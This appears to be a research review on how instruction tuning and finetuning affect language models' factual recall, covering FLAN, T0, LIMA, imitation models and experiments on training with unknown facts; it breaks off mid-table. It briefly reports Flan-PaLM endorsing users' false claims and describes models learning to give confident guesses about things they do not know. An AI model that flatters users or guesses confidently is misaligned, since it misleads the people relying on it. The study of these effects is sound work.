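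The effect of instruction tuning depended on model size more than the team expected. Tuning improved results on held-out tasks for models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened them for models with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that learning roughly 40 tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has enough left over to learn the general skill of following instructions.

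Tuning also did little for some kinds of task, even with the full-sized model. Some tests of common sense ask the model to finish a sentence, which pretraining already teaches it to do. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to. This would be expected if tuning mostly helps a model understand requests, since these tests contained no request that the model could misunderstand.

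Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion about size in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They tuned T5, an open Google model, on a similar mixture and named the result T0. With 11 billion parameters, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times as large. Tuning also helped a 3-billion-parameter version.

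"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" gives two possible explanations for its disagreement with FLAN. T5 has a different architecture from FLAN's model and learned to fill in gaps in text before it learned to continue it, which may be a better start. The prompts were also more varied, because 36 contributors wrote them and were encouraged to be creative. In one prompt, for a dataset of paraphrases, the user poses as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions.

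T0's main results are of little use for judging factual accuracy, because the 11 datasets test skills such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The most relevant evidence comes from 14 tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests by many contributors. One task is to tell true statements from common misconceptions. At least one version of T0 beat all of Google's untuned comparison models on 13 of the 14 tasks, including the misconceptions task.

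The T0 experiments are more informative about consistency. Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same inference test in ten wordings. It scored 58.8% with the wording OpenAI had used, but its median with the other nine was 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Training T0 on more prompts per dataset raised its median score and reduced the variation between wordings on most of the 11 datasets. Adding more datasets also raised the median, but did not reliably reduce the variation.

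Instructions could also lower a model's score. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, T0's median score was 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them, although its knowledge was the same in both cases.

### From 62 datasets to 1,800 tasks

Google's next collection, Flan 2022, combined FLAN's data, T0's prompts and several other sources into 1,836 tasks. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured its effect on scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test with four options per question that covers 57 subjects, from the sciences to business and health. MMLU was not part of the training data. It requires reasoning as well as knowledge, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model recalls more facts.

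The team tuned T5 models of five sizes on anywhere from 8 tasks to the full set. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised MMLU scores by roughly the same number of points, so going from 900 tasks to 1,800 helped about as much as going from 50 to 100. Only the smallest model peaked before the full set. The researchers caution against expecting the trend to continue without attention to the variety and quality of the tasks.

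They also removed ingredients one at a time and compared the collection with its predecessors. All the models in this table are the same 3-billion-parameter T5 before tuning, and the figures are percentages correct on MMLU:

| Tuning data | No examples in prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Flan 2022 without chain-of-thought data | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Flan 2022 without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 |
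| Flan 2022 without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| Original FLAN data | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| T0's pool of prompts | 46.1 | 34.1 |

Adding chain-of-thought data, in which written-out reasoning comes before the answer, raised scores by about 3 points without examples in the prompt and 5.5 with them. Reversed tasks, which give the model an answer and ask it to write the question, raised scores the most, by 9 to 11 points. They reuse the ordinary tasks' items, so they add no facts. Seeing a fact in both directions may make it easier to recall, but the simpler explanation is that a wider range of requests taught the model to handle unfamiliar ones.

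Models tuned on the two older collections did worse when the prompt contained examples. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to training that focused on prompts without examples. Training on a mix of the two kinds of prompt improved results on both, and results on prompts without examples improved even when only 5% of the training prompts had them.

The table is also relevant to the dispute about small models. A 3-billion-parameter T5 tuned on FLAN's original data scored 41.4%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. This hints that the poor results at 8 billion parameters came from the base model rather than from FLAN's plainer prompts, though a proper test would also need T5's score before tuning.

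In the largest experiment, Google applied the recipe to PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting model, Flan-PaLM, beat PaLM by 9.4% on average and scored 75.2% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt. The average covers several kinds of test, including mathematics problems in many languages, so it does not measure factual improvement. Flan-PaLM scored about 23 points higher on MMLU than the 3-billion-parameter T5 tuned on similar data, but most of that difference presumably comes from PaLM's size and pretraining. Google later tested Flan-PaLM on medical questions, where wrong answers matter more.

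### What short answers leave out

A multiple-choice test shows the model the right answer. A model can pick it by ruling out the others, or because it looks slightly more probable, and still write something false when given no options. Tests such as TriviaQA do require recall, but only of a name, a date or a short phrase, so they don't measure the accuracy of anything else the model might say.

Longer answers give a model more chances to be wrong. Suppose it writes a short biography containing 20 statements, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, about 36% of such biographies will contain no errors. A model could therefore do very well on trivia questions and still make a mistake in most of its biographies.

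These scores also count wrong answers and abstentions alike as failures. FLAN's reading-comprehension results suggest that this hid a problem. Without examples, FLAN scored 79.5 on SQuADv1, where every question has an answer in the passage, and 40.9 on SQuADv2, where about half do not. A model that did equally well on the answerable questions and always answered the others would score about 40. FLAN's result is therefore close to the expected score of a model that almost always gives an answer, even when the passage contains none, and three worked examples did not help.

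Nor do these scores measure sycophancy. Flan-PaLM, for one, would endorse false claims if the user did.

### Academic datasets and real requests

To test how well this kind of tuning suited OpenAI's customers, Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data and another on about a million from T0's. They kept the version of each that their reward model scored highest. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN-tuned model's 78% of the time, and to the T0-tuned model's 79% of the time.

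Both tuned models were better than plain GPT-3 and about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prompt. This resembles the TriviaQA result, where tuning helped about as much as ten examples in the prompt. Both tuned models lost to the version of GPT-3 given only supervised finetuning on contractors' demonstrations. The FLAN-tuned model won about 30% of comparisons with it and the T0-tuned model about 27%. Labellers preferred a model trained on 13,000 prompts with answers written for the purpose to models trained on a million examples from public datasets.

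The OpenAI researchers offer two explanations. The first is that academics tend to build datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming. The second is that public datasets contain too narrow a range of the inputs that real users would type.

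Neither explanation concerns factual accuracy, and the 78% figure doesn't show that InstructGPT got more facts right. InstructGPT had the advantage of being trained on similar prompts, and people could easily prefer a fuller answer with an error to a short, correct one. The comparison does show that good scores on academic tasks were a poor guide to whether people would like a model's answers.

Ouyang and colleagues suggested that training on both kinds of data would produce the most broadly capable model, and developers now do this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes supervised finetuning, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the first two stages, lists their data. About 90,000 of the roughly 2.1 million supervised finetuning examples, or 4%,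 come from FLAN, and another 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Others include about 228,000 examples of using tools, 186,000 of programming in Python and 137,000 of following precise instructions. The preference stage also includes FLAN data, in about 16,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

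## Does finetuning add facts, lose them or change how they come out?

Finetuning on ordinary instruction data seems to add few facts to a model. It can also make the model worse at producing facts that it gave correctly as a base model, and in one family of open models the loss was large. It is unclear whether post-training erased those facts or only stopped the models from producing them. Most of the related evidence favours the second explanation, but none of it directly tests the affected models.

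### The case for a thousand examples

FLAN's trivia scores suggested that tuning mostly makes existing knowledge easier to retrieve. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalized this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

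To test this, they finetuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The questions varied widely, but the answers shared a style. The set contained about 750,000 tokens, which leaves little room for new facts.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, also named LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as the other assistant's 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of LLaMA 65B tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate experiment, training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not raise ChatGPT's ratings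 of how helpful its answers were.

These results are good evidence about style, but Zhou and colleagues never measured factual accuracy. That matters because a model that can produce a fact may still get it wrong, as LIMA does in one of their sample conversations. It mentions Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, but a few turns later, when the user asks for a fuller description of the landing, it has Buzz Aldrin step out first and Armstrong follow. The user had asked for a fictional essay, but nothing in the request called for swapping the astronauts.

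### Copying ChatGPT's answers

The same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested factual knowledge directly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Many developers were then finetuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported near parity with ChatGPT. The researchers built two training sets to see what such models learned. One was a broad mixture of conversations and answers that people had collected from ChatGPT. The other had 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, the test based on Google searches.

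Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best broad imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, the same kind of training lowered the score. These are the percentages correct for two sizes of LLaMA:

| Training after pretraining | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT mixture | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar short questions | 22 | 27 |

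ChatGPT itself scored 31. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style from the broad mixture. GPT-4 rated 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% or more after finetuning. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, while the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. Crowdworkers without much time or expertise could easily take such answers for accurate ones.

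The drops in the table may overstate the loss of knowledge, because chatty answers can lose points for style, as probably happened on InstructGPT's reading tests. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training is a poor match for this kind of test. Some of the gains from the narrower set could come from new facts, since ChatGPT supplied the answers. But its 6,000 examples cover only a small part of what people search for, so practice at giving short answers probably explains much of the improvement.

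Gudibande and colleagues concluded that finetuning mainly helps extract knowledge a model already has. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the base model, but not with the amount of imitation data. They also warned that training a model to copy facts it lacks could teach it to guess.

### The instruction tax

The superficial alignment hypothesis implies that a tuned model should recall about as many facts as its base model. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, found large exceptions. They were preparing an entry for a contest in which models of up to 32 billion parameters list facts from memory, without search or finetuning. To choose a model, they asked each candidate for the areas of 100 places and accepted any answer within 5% of the true figure.

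They gave the base models an unfinished sentence to complete, such as "The total area of Vygozero is". They asked the tuned models both through their chat format and with the same kind of unfinished sentence. They drew 8 to 12 answers to each question and calculated two scores. The first is the share of questions for which the most frequent answer was right. The second, which they call the ceiling, is the share for which at least one answer was right.

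| Model | Base, sentence | Tuned, chat | Tuned, sentence | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% | 87% |

The tuned chat version of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, scored 29 percentage points lower than the base version. Giving the tuned version the same unfinished sentences as the base version did not help, so the chat format did not cause the drop. The drop was only 8 points for the older Gemma 2 27B and for Mistral Nemo, a model from the French company Mistral AI.

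The contest also covered the seating capacity of venues, countries' neighbours, companies' stock exchanges, the cities where people died and the winners of awards. The official score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and wrong answers. When no answer exists, as for the place of death of a living person, only an empty response gets credit. Khalil and Mourad's full system scored 0.684 with the base version of Gemma 3 27B. Their best system for the tuned version scored 0.568, even though it had a detailed prompt, worked examples and a step that checked each candidate answer. The base version scored 0.203 higher on areas but only 0.012 higher on countries' neighbours, where both versions were nearly perfect.

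The overall gap of 0.116 reflects both post-training and differences between the two systems. When Khalil and Mourad ran the same system on both versions, the gap was 0.085 for each Gemma 3 model, 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B. So roughly three quarters of the gap for Gemma 3 27B came from the changed weights.

### Did Gemma 3 forget?

Khalil and Mourad infer from the lower ceiling that the tuned model forgot facts it had learned. But the ceiling depends on how varied the samples are, as well as on what the model has stored. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ samples is

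$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An answer with a 10% probability has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 12 samples. If post-training concentrates probability on the model's most likely answer and leaves the right one with 1%, that chance falls to 11%. The ceiling would drop sharply, even though the right answer might still be the second most likely.

Post-training narrows the range of answers models give. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of calls. They also asked models to choose options with stated probabilities, and measured the mismatch between those probabilities and the models' choices from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (no overlap). In three model families, the average mismatch rose from about 0.2 in the base models to between 0.34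 and 0.54 in the tuned ones. In OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every stage, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised finetuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Repeated sampling can therefore miss information that a different question brings out. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how the public had answered 100 survey questions, its error was 0.22. When they had it answer as 100 different people and pooled the replies, the error was 0.46. However, they exclude factual recall from their findings, so this supports the objection to Khalil and Mourad only by analogy.

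Narrower sampling also can't easily explain the other score. If post-training had only made the base model's most frequent answers more frequent, the top answer to most questions would have stayed the same, and accuracy would have stayed near 88%. It fell to 58% with the same kind of prompt, so post-training must have changed which answers Gemma 3 gives most often. The facts may be gone, or the prompt may no longer retrieve them.

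There is good evidence that a model can hold a fact it fails to produce. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B's top-ranked answer was right for 17.2% of questions drawn from the DBpedia database, but a right answer was among its top five for 57.9%. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes more extreme cases, in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Therefore, 8 to 12 samples are far too few to establish that a model has lost a fact.

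In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), who also studied sampling, trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries. One copy saw each capital only in a plain statement. The other saw it in five forms, including a question and a command. Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all in plain statements.

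When asked to complete "The capital of X is", both copies recalled the new capitals almost perfectly. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements got 0.0% right and the other got 97.7%. The first copy had still learned the capitals. Adding one fixed adjustment to its internal state just before the answer, with no information about any particular capital, raised its list score from 0% to 92.1%. Even practice with wrong capitals in another form raised the list score to 63.9%. This fits FLAN's results, where practice with instructions mattered more than the facts in the training data.

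The experiment used small models and mostly invented facts, and the failures came from an unfamiliar form of request rather than from a developer's post-training. But it suggests a test for Gemma 3 that Khalil and Mourad did not try. If a little finetuning on the areas of some lakes restored correct answers about the areas of others, the tuned model could not have lost those facts.

Khalil and Mourad's comparison also cannot show that instruction tuning itself caused the loss. They used the versions that developers released, so what they call instruction tuning includes each developer's whole post-training. As they note, the small losses in Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo are evidence that a large loss is avoidable. On areas, the base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 16 points higher than Gemma 2 27B's, but its chat version scored 5 points lower than Gemma 2 27B's.

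The scores on areas have a smaller problem. Khalil and Mourad tried several wordings on the same 100 questions and reported each model's score with its best wording. This inflates every score, especially for a model whose results vary a lot between wordings. It is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points, particularly as the official test also showed a sizeable loss. A gap of 8 points is eight questions, and part of it could easily be chance.

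### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Other researchers have looked inside models to see what post-training changes. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied how models choose between a fact from pretraining and a false claim in the prompt. A typical prompt says that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then starts the same sentence again and stops before the sport. The researchers either gave the false claim in one short sentence or expanded it into a convincing passage about Messi's career in the NBA. The table shows how often each model followed the false claim:

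| Model | Short claim, base | Short claim, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made models defer less to what the user wrote when the claims were short. But the tuned models still followed a well-written falsehood almost every time, so this resistance is of little use against misinformation that comes with supporting detail. Some of the change may also come from a weaker habit of copying, since a base model tends to repeat a sentence that has just appeared.

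Pandere and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of the text to the current position. In each family, eight or nine of the ten heads with the most influence on the choice were the same before and after tuning. Switching off the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer cut the base Gemma model's rate of following short claims by 83 points, while switching off five random heads from the same part of the network made almost no difference. Tuning seems to have adjusted the strength of existing heads rather than replaced them.

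This gives limited support to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The models were small, the answers were single tokens, and most of the facts were about athletes. The finding also concerns the parts of the model that choose between two sources, so it doesn't show that every fact in memory survived.

*Represented but misread* (2026) is less favourable to the hypothesis. It compares what models represent about a text with the judgements they give about it. After post-training, some models, including Gemma 3, had less information available at the point where they answer, although their representation of the text itself remained intact. The change involved weights in the early layers and affected the quality of the judgements, so it was not only a change in output format. The judgements concerned a text in the prompt, not facts from memory, but a similar change could explain how Gemma 3 lost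 the ability to give areas that it still stores.

### How firmly a model holds a fact

Post-training might also change how easily other information dislodges a fact. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure this. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to label statements as true, false or neither. They call a statement a belief if the probe labels it true. The stability of a belief $P$ is

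$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\left|\{x \in X \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}\right|}{\left|X \setminus \{P\}\right|}$$

Here $X$ is the set of statements that the probe does not label false. $\Pr(P \mid x)$ is the probability of truth that a second probe gives to the sentence "Given $x$, $P$", and $t$ is the lowest such probability among the model's beliefs when they stand alone. If the researchers pair the belief that Surat is in India with 100 other statements, and its probability stays above $t$ in 88 of the pairs, its stability is 0.88.

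That was also the typical average for statements about cities across 12 tuned models, compared with 0.71 for statements about what drugs treat. Dies and colleagues then had a simulated user dispute the models' answers. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although the effect was clearly above zero in only 11.

They also compared the tuned models with their base versions. Stability was higher after tuning in 28 of 36 comparisons and lower in several others, and the size of the difference varied widely. Higher stability doesn't mean greater accuracy, and the comparison can't detect facts that post-training removed because it includes only statements that the probe labels true in both versions.

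### Which version of the claim survives?

Part of the difficulty is that the superficial alignment hypothesis is vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis does not precisely define terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Some critics assume that a model that already has the knowledge for a task should need very little finetuning to reach its best score. They consider the hypothesis incomplete because many tasks need a lot of finetuning. Its defenders can reply that needing more finetuning does not prove the model lacked the knowledge.

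Finetuning can add facts to a model. Jang and colleagues used it to teach a model 1,000 fictional capitals, and the model recalled nearly all of those they tested. General instruction data appears to add little knowledge, however, because it contains few facts compared with pretraining data and mostly teaches the model how to respond. The FLAN and imitation results both support this.

Tuning can change which facts a model can produce when asked, so the idea that it changes only the manner of answering is right only if "manner" includes this. Gemma 3 may well still store the areas it stopped giving, but someone who asks for one gets a wrong number either way. A base model's recall may not survive post-training, so developers need to test the same facts before and after.

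## Why can imitating good answers teach a model to guess?

Supervised finetuning trains a model to reproduce answers written by someone who may know things the model doesn't. When those answers contain facts the model lacks, it can learn to give specific answers even when it doesn't know them. Experiments with short questions support this explanation, and replacing training answers the model didn't know with "I don't know" greatly reduced the guessing. The same experiments showed that learning new facts can also make a model get old ones wrong, probably for a different reason.

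### When the writer knows more than the model

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and finetuning as learning how to turn that graph into answers. A demonstration that gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction teaches the model to output facts from its graph, provided the graph contains that one. But if a demonstration names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph doesn't contain the film, the model learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact.

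Gao (2021) had made a similar argument in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*. A model that imitates a better-informed person has to guess the information it lacks, and it then acts as confidently as the person who had it.

Suppose a contractor answers two questions about birthdays. The base model gives the first person's correct date a probability of 0.9. It knows nothing about the second person's birthday, so it puts half its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over 365 dates. If each answer is a single token, the losses are

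$$-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\frac{0.5}{365} \approx 6.59$$

Training can lower the second loss by making the model memorise that date, but this doesn't lower the loss on anyone else's birthday. Training can also move the probability on "I don't know" evenly to the 365 dates. That lowers the loss only to $\log 365$, or about 5.90, but it does so for every unknown birthday in the data. A model that learned this would give a date for any obscure person and be wrong 364 times out of 365.

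Conversely, if the contractor doesn't know the first person's birthday and writes "I don't know", the model learns to withhold a date it could have given.

| | Model knows the date | Model doesn't know the date |
|---|---|---|
| **Contractor writes the date** | Learns to recall | Learns to guess |
| **Contractor writes "I don't know"** | Learns to withhold | Learns to abstain |

The contractor who writes the example answers can't see whether the model knows a given fact, so some examples may train it to guess. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) concluded that supervised training therefore cannot teach a model to answer truthfully from memory, and that reinforcement learning is necessary because made-up answers usually score badly.

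Readers raised two good objections in the comments on Goldberg's post. The first was that supervised finetuning had made InstructGPT invent less. But that result came from closed-domain tasks, and Goldberg's argument covers only questions that the model must answer from memory. The second was that finetuning changes a model's weights, so the model might simply learn that the film is called *Solo*.

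### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They finetuned all the weights of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on questions generated from the Wikidata database.

First they had to find out what the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

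| Category | Base model's answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer never right, but at least one sample right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No right answers | Where is Benedict located? |

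Just over a third of the questions were Unknown. A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it in 170 attempts, but the Unknown label was accurate enough for this purpose, since the models got no more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right even after finetuning.

The researchers built training sets of 6,142 questions that differed in their share of Unknown facts but had the same mix of topics. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so training couldn't supply the answers. A drop in accuracy therefore meant that the model was failing on questions it could have answered before.

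The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown examples beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model reproduced every training answer, and the Unknown examples had become harmful. Gekhman and colleagues fitted this formula to the test accuracy, in percent:

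$$\mathrm{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. It implies that if half the examples are Unknown, learning them all lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes.

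Training only on Unknown facts did far more damage. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% with early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from the training data, so learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

The best training examples were facts the model only half knew. With early stopping, training on these MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for the firmly known HighlyKnown facts, mainly because the model improved on other facts it half knew. This counts against a strict reading of the hypothesis behind LIMA, because the choice of facts, as well as the format, affected how much stored knowledge the model could use.

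### What a model falls back on

These results show that known answers got worse, but Schulman's argument is mainly about questions the model can't answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied those directly. They reasoned that when a model can't connect a question with its answer, it can still learn which kinds of answer usually follow such questions. The best it can do is a "blind guess" that is the same for all of them:

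$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\in D_{\mathrm{unf}}} \mathcal{L}\left(P(y),\,s_i\right)$$

$D_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, each with a question $x_i$ and a training signal $s_i$, which is either a target answer or a reward. $P(y)$ is a distribution over answers that doesn't depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a finetuned model would default to $P(y)$ whenever a new question was unfamiliar enough.

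They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B, a Meta base model. In one experiment with multiple-choice MMLU questions, they arranged the training data so that the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

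The researchers also finetuned three copies of the model on TriviaQA. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it increasingly gave that reply instead. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and its use of the phrase did not depend on familiarity. To learn when to say "I don't know", the model therefore had to see the phrase paired with questions it couldn't answer.

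Gekhman and colleagues got a similar result when they relabelled the Unknown half of a training set. With early stopping, the model trained on the original labels answered every test question and got 43.0% right, while the model trained on the new labels answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention none, the second model scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.2 points. Further training no longer lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered.

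Goldberg's remedy, reinforcement learning, stops the guessing only if the reward for abstaining is high enough. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options would score −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost it 3 points, and to abstain when abstaining lost it none.

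Reward models can have the same problem. Kang and colleagues trained one on biographies written by GPT-3.5, some of which contained true facts that Llama 2 7B didn't know. This reward model scored unfamiliar claims too highly. They trained another on Llama 2 7B's own attempts, which mostly had errors and low scores when the subject was unfamiliar. After supervised finetuning alone, 47% of the claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies were true. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second.

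### Why known answers got worse

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment on the open model families Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, using equal numbers of known and unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% within two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when they trained it on known facts alone.

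They then tested whether a habit of guessing could explain the loss. If so, learning any set of unknown facts should cause about the same loss. The researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. This difference makes both guessing and a lack of storage capacity unlikely explanations.

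Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between similar names. In their simplified account, the model links an internal representation $k_x$ of each subject $x$ to a vector $u_y$ for its answer $y$. Learning that a new place $x_j$ is in country $a_j$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $x_h$ by

$$\delta_y^{(j)}(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_{a_j}-\bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j},\ k_{x_h}\rangle$$

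Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the model's representations of the two places overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, while learning the same about a random identifier barely affects Milan. When the researchers built names with four degrees of overlap and trained on 10,000 facts of each kind, the losses rose with the overlap, from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

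*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Interference explains most of the lost accuracy better than guessing does, but that doesn't refute Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on places their model knew well, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions their model couldn't answer. A single round of finetuning could easily cause both problems. A model might also learn to guess about strange identifiers but not about ordinary city names, so the experiment doesn't rule out that guessing caused some of the loss.

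### Recognising a familiar name

Relabelling works only if something inside the model distinguishes familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate components, each a direction in the space of possible activity. Some of these directions indicated whether the model recognised an entity as one it could recall facts about.

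The researchers could adjust these directions to make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. They had trained the autoencoders on the base model, yet the directions also controlled refusals in the chat version, so the researchers suggest that chat finetuning repurposed an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally pass on facts about an entity.

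However, a model can recognise a name without having learned every fact about the person. Its training data may include a researcher's papers but not their birthday. This is one possible reason DeepSeek-V3 guessed Adam Kalai's birthday instead of abstaining.

### Longer answers and ordinary instruction data

Most of these experiments used small sets of short questions, and some trained for far longer than a developer normally would. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used 3,468 prompts and full-length answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. They split the answers into claims and tested whether Qwen 3 4B's base model could recall each one consistently. The model failed to do so for 21% of the claims that required knowledge.

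The researchers then varied the share of known claims while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same. They asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
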